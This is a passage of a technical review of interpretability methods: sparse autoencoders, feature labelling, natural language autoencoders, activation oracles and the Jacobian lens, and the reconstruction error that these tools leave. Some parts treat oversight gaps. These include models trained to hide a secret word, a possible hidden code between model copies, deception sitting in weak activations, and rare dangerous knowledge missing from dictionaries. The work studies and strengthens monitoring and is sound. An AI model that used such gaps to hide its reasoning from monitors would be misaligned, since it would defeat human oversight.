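A fixed k is crude, since a comma in a list probably involves fewer concepts than the last word of a legal argument. BatchTopK, a later version, pools the readings from a batch of activations and keeps the largest. With 1,000 activations and k = 50, it keeps the 50,000 largest readings, so some activations can have 20 active features and others 100. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooling, so the features listed for one text don't depend on the other texts in its batch.

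JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, deals with weak false readings. Suppose a feature's reading is about 5 when its concept is present, and as high as 1 when other concepts merely overlap with it. An ordinary ReLU lets the false readings through. A bias of −1 would block them, but it would also reduce the true reading to 4. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold θ:

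JumpReLU(t) = t if t > θ, and 0 otherwise.

With θ = 1, the false readings disappear and the true one stays at 5. The penalty in this design is λ times the number of active features, regardless of their strength, so it doesn't cause shrinkage. However, a tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing, so it doesn't show which way to move the threshold during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimated the effect from readings very close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK at reconstruction, and people found randomly chosen features from both designs about equally easy to interpret.

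Matryoshka SAEs address a problem that gets worse as dictionaries grow, in which specific features replace all or part of a general one. In a small dictionary, one feature may respond to all punctuation marks. A larger dictionary has room for separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, and dropping the general feature can make the representation sparser because only the specific feature is then active for each mark. Sometimes the general feature remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a feature for female words and names in a dictionary of 300 features. The matching feature in a dictionary of 1,000 no longer responded to "Lily", because that name now had its own feature. Someone reading the larger dictionary could wrongly conclude that the model does not treat Lily as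 a female name.

The remedy is to train several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. For example, the first 1,000 features might have to rebuild x by themselves, then the first 10,000, then all 100,000. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖²,

where each x̂ uses only the features in its own group. (An auxiliary term, which helps to keep features in use, is left out here.) The first 1,000 features can't rely on a specialist feature for "Lily" further down the list, so they have to cover female names in general. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, this design left far fewer holes and produced fewer combined features, at a small cost in reconstruction. It did not settle which features belong in the dictionary, however. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nothing in the method ensures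 that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

### The size of real dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is less than 0.001% of the features in the largest dictionary. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

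Many of the entries never became active. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it stayed at zero throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues used the same definition for their dictionary of GPT-4. Subtracting the dead features gives the number that could appear in a catalogue:

| Model | Features in dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.03 million |
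| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | about 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

The largest Claude dictionary has eight times as many entries as the medium one but only a little over four times as many live ones. A feature that stops activating during training no longer affects the reconstruction, so training on the main loss can't improve it. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die if they did nothing to prevent it. They started each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector and added a loss term that trains dead features to reproduce the current reconstruction error. With both measures, they got more live features for GPT-4 than the largest Claude dictionary has, from half as many entries. This reflects better training and is not evidence that GPT-4 knew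 more concepts. Some features counted as dead may just be rare, since a concept that comes up once in 100 million tokens would probably be missing from the sample.

Training the GPT-4 dictionary took 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues also found that, among models with GPT-4's architecture, larger ones needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so a catalogue of a larger model would presumably need more entries.

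More recent open releases have mostly used smaller dictionaries but covered many more layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has separate dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, in widths of about 16,000 and 256,000 features. At four depths in each model, the residual stream also has a dictionary of about a million features. The suite uses JumpReLU and Matryoshka training, has versions for the chat models, and includes transcoders, which are related tools that model what an MLP block computes. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had by then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

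Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models, with two settings for each model. It has a separate dictionary for each layer and setting, 544 in total, each with between 32,000 and 128,000 features. Almost none of the dictionaries have a significant number of dead features. For the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, the dictionaries for one setting contain more than 5 million features, although many of these are probably the same concept at successive layers. He, Wang and colleagues released another suite in 2026 for three smaller Qwen3 chat models. For two of those models, it covers the same three places in each layer as Gemma Scope 2.

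### Choices made before anyone reads the catalogue

SAEs spare researchers from listing concepts, but they still have to choose the training text, the layer, the width and the sparsity.

A concept must appear often enough in the training text to get a dictionary entry. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, one trained on general reasoning problems and the other on a large collection of mathematics. Neither would be a natural place to look for the model's knowledge of poisons, for example. The length of the excerpts also matters. Gao and colleagues used excerpts of only 64 tokens for GPT-4, and acknowledge that this may be too short to show the model's most interesting behaviour. In at least one case, the form of the data seems to matter less than its content. Templeton and colleagues trained on text alone, yet their feature for the Golden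 Gate Bridge also responds to photographs of it.

The choice of layer determines which stage of the model's processing the dictionary describes. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, expecting abstract concepts there, while Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, before the processing becomes specialized for predicting the next token. We would therefore learn little about how the models differ by comparing the two dictionaries. Training a dictionary on every layer avoids the choice but produces many near-duplicate features, and separate dictionaries can still miss part of a concept that is spread over several layers.

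A wider dictionary has room for rarer concepts, but also for finer divisions of common ones. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when researchers doubled the size of a dictionary, only about a third of the features in the larger one represented something new. Lower reconstruction error doesn't prove that the extra features are useful. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one feature active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate feature for each, but a reader would learn nothing from it.

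An SAE's sparsity, which researchers long treated as a matter of preference within limits, can determine whether its features are correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* using artificial activations made from 50 known directions, with 11 present on average. An SAE that also averaged 11 active features recovered all 50 directions. One that averaged 18 mixed some of them together but still got many right. When the average was 5, every feature included parts of others that tended to occur, or tended not to occur, alongside it. In a language model, a feature for French poetry might include a negative component for Harry Potter because the two rarely appear together.

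The contaminated dictionary also had the lower reconstruction error, at 2.73 compared with 4.88 for a dictionary that contained the true directions and had the same limit of 5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when the limit is too low, training moves away from the correct directions even if it starts from them. Choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction at a given sparsity has been common practice, but it could therefore mean rejecting the correct one.

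Their artificial data satisfied the linear representation hypothesis by design, which real activations may not. But a measure of how much the learned directions overlap, which had identified the right setting in the artificial data, also identified the setting for Gemma 2 2B at which single features best detected known concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in common use allow too few active features. Allowing too many can be just as damaging. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another artificial test, with 128 true features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50. The published dictionaries range from about 10 active features per token in parts of Gemma Scope 2 to nearly 300 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and nobody knows the true number for either model.

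## Having language models name features and describe activations

The features in a dictionary have no names, and nobody could label millions of them by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels. They then test how well each label predicts when its feature is active. More recent tools describe a single activation in words without using a dictionary.

### Writing and scoring a label

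Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that does both steps. *Group-SAE* (2024), which trains one dictionary for a group of layers, used the pipeline on 64 randomly chosen features. The researchers recorded where each feature was active across 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash twenty 32-token excerpts, ten that activated the feature and ten chosen at random, and asked for a description. Then they gave the same model only the description and had it predict where the feature would be active. The model picks out whole excerpts in detection scoring and individual tokens in fuzzing.

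Templeton and colleagues examined one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet by hand and concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. The feature became active when the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in a short Python program. It also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not to "rihgt" in ordinary English. Division by zero and attempts to add text to a number activated it too. A label based only on the Python misspelling, such as "misspelled names in Python", would therefore be too narrow.

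Suppose a feature activates on errors in code, but an automatic labeller sees only misspellings and labels it "misspelled variable names". A scorer then uses the label to predict which of 20 new excerpts activate the feature. Ten of them do, of which four contain a misspelled name and six contain other errors. (These numbers are invented.) The scorer identifies only the four with misspellings and correctly rejects the ten random excerpts that don't activate the feature, so it is right about 14 out of 20, or 70%. With the label "errors in code", it would get all 20 right. With "computer code", it would also identify all ten activating excerpts, but it would wrongly include any random excerpt that contained working code. If there were one such excerpt, the score would be 95%.

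Testing a label against random texts reveals when it is too narrow but does little to reveal when it is too broad. For a label such as "errors in code", near misses like code without errors would make a harder test. Broad labels also tend to fit several features. Templeton and colleagues suspect that Claude 3 Sonnet has many features for different kinds of error, and "errors in code" might be a passable label for all of them. Research cited in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) calls this "descriptive collision". In a catalogue, these features would look like a long run of duplicates, and their differences would be lost.

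A label written from activating texts also leaves out how the feature affects the model's output. For example, a feature might activate on the names of countries and make the model more likely to write the names of cities. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used steering to show that standard labels often miss such effects. It proposes writing labels from the tokens that become more likely when the feature is strengthened, or from the tokens that score highest when the model's final output step is applied directly to the feature's direction. These labels predicted the feature's effect on the output better than standard labels did, and combining the two kinds worked best overall. The new labels also helped the researchers find texts that activated some features previously thought to be dead.

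Paulo and colleagues added intervention scoring, which tests whether changing a feature affects the model's output in a way that makes sense. Some features that seem to have no clear meaning under the other scores do well on this one. In the code example, the effects matched the label. When Templeton and colleagues forced the feature to three times its highest normal value, Claude reported an error in a program that had none. When they forced it to a large negative value, Claude was given a program with a real bug and predicted the output of the corrected version.

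### The dispute over the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature in any dictionary is probably the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues held it at ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. To check the feature's label, they had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 tokens on which the feature was active, from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label fits the highlighted words exactly). The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included references to other bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and monuments elsewhere, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened.

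*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an essay published soon after the paper, argued that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" was misleading. Its author estimated from Anthropic's own graph that less than 10% of the feature's activations fit the label, and that a typical text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. The essay compares this to calling water "the drowning liquid". The objection matters less for steering the model, since that can be done by pushing the feature far above its normal range, where the label is accurate. But an alarm for code errors or deception would give far too many false positives, and raising the threshold to avoid them would miss some real cases.

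Templeton and colleagues had already offered several explanations for the weak activations. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence, or mark related ideas. The dictionary might separate concepts imperfectly, or overlapping directions might interfere with one another. They also argued that the strongest activations influence behaviour most, and that setting weak ones to zero can make a feature more specific without adding much reconstruction error. The thresholds in JumpReLU dictionaries have a similar effect. One reader of the essay agreed that strong activations should count for more, but noted that weak ones still affect the model's predictions. If so, something like deception could be partly represented in the weak activations of features with harmless-sounding names.

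I think both sides are largely right about the evidence. The strong activations show that Claude 3 Sonnet represents the bridge, which is enough to include it in a list of the model's concepts. But someone looking up which features are active on particular sentences would find the label "Golden Gate Bridge" on many where it doesn't belong. A more accurate entry would give the range of activation strengths for which the label is correct.

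A label can also fail because the feature is inactive on some texts that match it. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure how often this happens, partly because it is difficult to generate an unbiased sample of matching texts. They did confirm that the bridge feature was, on average, the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

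### Translating an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder does away with features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic trained them on three Claude models. Like an SAE, the system compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation. If h is the original and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

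‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, since it has the text as input and the correct activation as its target. The verbaliser has no correct text to copy, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the best reconstructions.

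This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Two copies of a language model could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. After training on the summaries, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

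During training, the descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although some of the gains were small. For example, the system for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on a classification test. These tests are useful for comparing versions, but they don't show that the method finds anything new, because a language model that only read the original text would probably do well on all of them.

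Editing the descriptions provides better evidence. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between its outputs to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", though only about half the attempts succeeded and some of the lines were odd. The description had apparently identified something the model was using to plan its rhyme.

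The main weakness is that the verbaliser makes things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the source text. False claims were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

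All these checks concern claims about the text. A statement that the model suspects a trick, for example, cannot be checked against a source passage, and we cannot assume that such statements are false at the same rate. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may infer something that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly use it to generate hypotheses and then test them in other ways, including in Anthropic's audits of models before release.

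The method doesn't need a list of concepts, although the initial summaries probably influence which topics the descriptions mention. But it is slow, because it describes one activation at a time and writes about 500 tokens for each. Describing a single layer's activations for all 3 billion tokens that Goodfire collected from Kimi K2 would take about 1.5 trillion tokens of output. Someone would then have to merge the results, because the same concept could appear in thousands of descriptions under different words. A much smaller sample might still be useful, since language models can search and group the descriptions, but it would mostly miss rare knowledge.

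### Putting questions to an activation

An activation oracle answers a specific question instead of writing a general description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a language model to read prompts that contain ordinary text and a few placeholder tokens. At each placeholder they add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling it to the same length:

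h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The rest of the prompt might be "Is this a positive sentiment?" or "What is the assistant's tone?" The training set has about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one graphics processor.

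Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could find information that was missing from the text. One test used 20 models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a similar test with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. Across four such tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier interpretability method.

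Another test comes closer to cataloguing facts. Karvonen and colleagues taught models six details, such as a favourite food, about each of 100 fictional people. They then gave the models a prompt containing only a person's name and asked the oracle about the details. It answered about 14% correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models answered over 80% correctly when asked open-ended questions directly. The oracle may be poor at reading activations, or many of the details may not be in the activations until the model is asked about them. Either way, a list compiled with this method would omit most of what these models had learned.

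Oracles also often guess when they have little to go on, because they are not trained to express uncertainty. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, small changes in the wording of a question moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. The question can also suggest a plausible answer, which makes an invented one harder to recognise. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, in which case a good score would be weak evidence about the model's internal processing. Testing oracles on secrets and fictional biographies guards against this, because the answers are not in the text.

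For a catalogue, an oracle is closer to a very flexible probe than to a dictionary. It can handle questions it wasn't trained on, but someone has to ask them. Karvonen and colleagues also used a general request to describe what was happening in a text. This removes the need for a specific target, but the answer still covers only the activations in the prompt.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a much cheaper tool that produces a ranked list of words. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures what an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. If we nudge the activation at one layer and position, the vectors in the final layer change slightly, both at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix that relates the nudge to the changes. The researchers average these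 matrices over many positions in 1,000 texts to get one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute

word scores = U · norm(Jh),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and U is the matrix it uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. This is like having a probe for every token in the vocabulary without collecting labelled examples. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so treats a middle layer as if it were already the last one.

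The lens can show steps that the model never writes down. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the copied sentence, the lens's top words included "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. Interventions suggest that the model uses the directions that the lens associates with these words. When asked to think of a sport and then name it, the model had "Soccer" in its lens output, and swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction changed its answer to rugby.

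The lens captures only a small part of each activation. The few word directions active at once account for no more than 10% of the variance at any layer, and the rest includes information the model uses. When Anthropic asked Sonnet 4.5 to supply the next word in a passage that called for an adjective, it chose one, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. "Adjective" did appear when Anthropic asked what part of speech would come next. The model used its knowledge of grammar both times, but the lens detected it only when the model needed the word "adjective" for its answer.

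The lens is also limited to concepts with a one-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, shows up as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts fit together, which is the same problem as in Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans".

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings were mostly noise. *R-lens* changed how the calculation passes backwards through the network so that fewer errors build up, and the clearer readings showed that the original method had caused at least some of the noise. In a sentence about the country where sushi originated, the new version showed "Japan" at the second layer, while the original first showed it at the fourteenth. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined this change with others in the J++ lens. They sort activations into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each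 cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights, which mainly serve to discard clusters that give poor readings. They also filter out spurious words. The lens is still one matrix per layer, and in their tests it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version.

Outside researchers have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reproduced several findings on Qwen 3.6 27B using just 25 texts to compute the Jacobians. Its author expects the Jacobian lens to produce false positives and miss some concepts, and considers it better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. *J-Lens*, a report of a failed replication, found that on GPT-2 the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested. Using five times as many texts made little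 difference. GPT-2 is a very small model from 2019, and Anthropic's paper leaves open whether small models have this kind of structure.

Unlike the other two tools, the lens comes with a fixed set of entries, one for each token. But these entries come from the vocabulary, so an untrained network with the same vocabulary would have the same ones. To learn which concepts a model has, a researcher would have to run it on a great deal of text and record which words the lens shows that are neither in the input nor about to appear in the output. This would be feasible because each reading takes little more than a matrix multiplication, but it would produce a list of words rather than of facts or skills.

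These tools may be more useful for naming the features in a dictionary than for replacing the dictionary. The lens can read a feature's direction just as it reads an activation, and *SAEVerbalizer* has a language model generate a label from the feature's own representation. Neither approach depends on finding the right example texts. Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding feature labelling to their oracles' training, but the results were too mixed to justify the extra complexity.

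## What the dictionaries leave out

A tool that labels features can only describe what the dictionary contains. Existing dictionaries have no feature for some of the concepts a model uses, and they fail to reproduce part of almost every activation (the reconstruction error). These omissions overlap, since a missing feature usually adds to the error. But a dictionary can have a small error and still lack many features, so researchers measure the two separately.

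### Looking for the London boroughs

Finding the missing concepts requires a list of things the model is known to know. Templeton and colleagues took families of concepts, such as cities and physicists, and put each member into a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They had Claude 3 Sonnet label the five features most active on the last token, then asked a person whether any label identified that concept in particular. A label about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman did not count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" just barely did.

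Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough when asked, and can name tens of streets in many of them. But even the largest dictionary, with 34 million entries, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true figure may be a little higher, because the search would miss a borough whose feature ranked below fifth or was poorly labelled. Coverage of individual streets is presumably far lower.

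Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. Frequently mentioned chemical elements nearly always had one, while obscure elements usually did not. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern for cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They estimated that, in each of their three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency in text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens.

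If this relationship holds at larger sizes, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. For a model like Qwen3-8B, such a dictionary would contain about 8 trillion learned numbers for a single layer, a thousand times as many as the model itself. It would also need far more text than the 40 billion tokens used for GPT-4's dictionary, which would contain the concept only about 40 times.

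The counts are rough, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb. A bigger uncertainty is why the rare concepts are missing. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Claude's, so this experiment can't show whether the SAE saw too few examples of those concepts or Claude itself had learned them less distinctly. The reconstruction can also contain information that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City, though someone searching the catalogue for the city by name would find nothing.

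### Why training favours common concepts

An SAE is trained to minimise the average loss over all tokens, so the value of a feature in training is proportional to how often it helps. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature. Splitting a common feature into two finer ones might reduce the loss by 0.01 on one token in a thousand, which lowers the average by 0.00001. Adding a feature for a rare concept might reduce the loss by 1 on one token in 10 million, which lowers the average by only 0.0000001. Training would favour the split because it lowers the average loss 100 times as much, although a reader would learn much less from it about what the model knows.

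Rare features also take longer to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a feature doesn't overlap with others, the average correction that ordinary gradient descent makes to its direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common item appears a hundredth as often as the most common. If concepts do too, then in a dictionary of 16,384 features the slowest direction takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. Adam, the optimiser used to train many SAEs, reduces this ratio, but under simplifying assumptions it is still at least 128.

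The same thing happens with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a search for a "purple underparts" feature in a dictionary trained on bird photographs. None of the four pictures retrieved for the best match showed a bird with purple underparts, apparently because the collection contained too few of them for the SAE to learn a feature.

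This bias is very unhelpful for a safety team. Newspapers and novels often mention biological weapons, so a dictionary probably has a general feature for them. The particular laboratory step that makes an attack feasible appears in very few documents, and a developer may have tried to remove even those from the training data. If the model learned the step anyway, the dictionary would probably have no entry for it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) make the same point about minimising average loss in *Decoding Dark Matter*, and argue that the largest losses matter more for safety than typical ones.

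A dictionary can also miss a concept that is common in a model's daily use because researchers trained the dictionary on a different kind of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a finding that dictionaries trained on chat conversations had features for refusing a request, but dictionaries trained on general web text did not.

### What explained variance measures

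The usual summary of the reconstruction error is explained variance,

explained variance = 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x),

where x and x̂ are the activation and its reconstruction, as before, and Var adds up the variances of all the coordinates.

Suppose each activation consists of only two numbers. The first is 3 for English text and −3 for French, and the second is 1 for sincere text and −1 for sarcastic text. If all four combinations are equally common, the total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. If a dictionary reproduces the first number exactly but always gives 0 for the second, the variance of its error is 1. Its explained variance is therefore 1 − 1/10, or 90%, even though its output is the same for sincere and sarcastic text in the same language.

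Something similar happens in real models, on a larger scale. Many language models produce enormous values in a few coordinates at certain tokens, often the first one in a text. These values draw attention towards those tokens, and they can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, they caused a single direction to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE reproduces this direction almost perfectly, which makes its score look much better than it is. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

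unexplained share outside that direction ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w).

In GPT-2, for example, w was 97%, so a dictionary with a reported error of 0.4% failed to explain about 13% (0.4/3) of the remaining 3% of the variance. In the most extreme case, a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside w unexplained.

Delisle and Tan trained these dictionaries themselves, and published ones are mostly less affected. For the original Gemma Scope, the error outside the dominant direction was 2% to 5% larger than the reported error. It was typically about twice the reported error for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times the reported error for Qwen-Scope. However, removing the 0.8% of Qwen-Scope activations with extreme values, as its developers had done in training, made the two figures almost equal. Delisle and Tan propose removing the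 dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the remaining error by about a third for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

Variance is also a poor guide to what matters for behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary that devoted 593 features to a single high-variance direction. When researchers replaced the activation's value along that direction with values from other texts, the model's output barely changed, except at the first token. Conversely, a low-variance part can have a large effect. In Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens, researchers split the model's vectors for various concepts into a small part, made from a few of the lens's word directions and carrying only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to name something in a category while swapping one part of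 a concept's vector for the matching part of another's. Swapping the small part put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A dictionary that reproduced only the remainder would explain over 90% of the variance but miss most of the effect. As Shi and colleagues note, nobody has tested whether real dictionaries leave out this small part.

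### How much worse the model gets

A more telling test is to put the reconstruction back into the model. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with the dictionary's version of it, and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. The measure is the model's usual loss, which is lower when it gives the correct token a higher probability. Reports often convert the result into a score called loss recovered:

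loss recovered = 1 − (L_dictionary − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model).

L_model is the normal loss, L_dictionary is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss with the whole activation set to zero. If these were 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, the score would be 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%.

The score makes the dictionary look better than it is, because setting the residual stream to zero wrecks the model and almost any reconstruction does better than that. Some researchers instead replace the activation with its average value, which does less damage and so gives the same dictionary a lower score. If that raised the loss only to 7.0, the score in the example would be 96%. Scores from papers that use different baselines therefore can't be compared.

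Gao and colleagues proposed measuring the damage from inserting a dictionary into a model by how much training it would take to build an equally bad model. With their 16-million-feature dictionary inserted, GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, but its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

This doesn't mean the dictionary contains only a tenth of what GPT-4 knows. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss can cancel out the gains from most of a training run, and the reconstruction may also distort things the dictionary does have features for. Still, a model presumably picks up much of its rarer knowledge and harder skills during the last 90% of its training compute, and a developer would most want to see the entries for those.

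Explained variance and loss recovered are both averages over tokens, so neither can reveal a few rare gaps. If a concept appears once in 10 million tokens and the dictionary reproduces none of the activation there, that gap leaves only about one ten-millionth of the variance unexplained. A dictionary that explained 99.99% of the variance could have a thousand such gaps. They would also barely change the average loss, unless each one did extraordinary damage to the model's predictions.

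### The dark matter

Researchers often call the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter". If it consisted simply of features that the SAE had not yet learned, a larger dictionary would eventually absorb it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by asking how much of the error one can predict from the activation itself. They fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error x − x̂ from x, using 150,000 activations, and checked it on another 97,000. This splits each activation into three parts:

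x = x̂ + Bx + remainder.

They call Bx the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

The example of language and sarcasm shows why missing features should produce linear error. The dictionary ignores the second coordinate, so the error is always that coordinate, and a matrix that copies it predicts the error perfectly. Nonlinear error can come from interfering features. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, the SAE reproduces each concept perfectly when it appears alone but returns only half the activation when two appear together. A matrix that correctly predicts no error for each concept alone must also predict no error for the pair, so it cannot account for the missing half.

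The errors were surprisingly predictable. The matrix typically predicted about half of the error vector, though this ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. The size of the error was even more predictable, with a linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length, and often more than 90%. The matrix also did more than correct for shrinkage. If it had only compensated for reconstructions that were too short, its predictions would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, but their cosine with it was only about 0.5.

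Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues could predict a large dictionary's error on each token quite well by multiplying a smaller dictionary's error by a constant. Nonlinear error helps explain this. In the middle layers, at a given sparsity, it stayed roughly the same however wide the dictionary was, so only the linear error shrank, and text with a lot of nonlinear error remained difficult at every size. Another reason is probably that most of the features a larger dictionary adds are rare, so each can reduce the error on only a few tokens.

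The nonlinear error seems to contain fewer unlearned features, though the evidence is modest. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on automatic labelling. The SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so that error presumably has some structure. Leaving it out also harms the model's predictions, since adding either part back to the reconstruction restored them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

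### Wider dictionaries and better encoders

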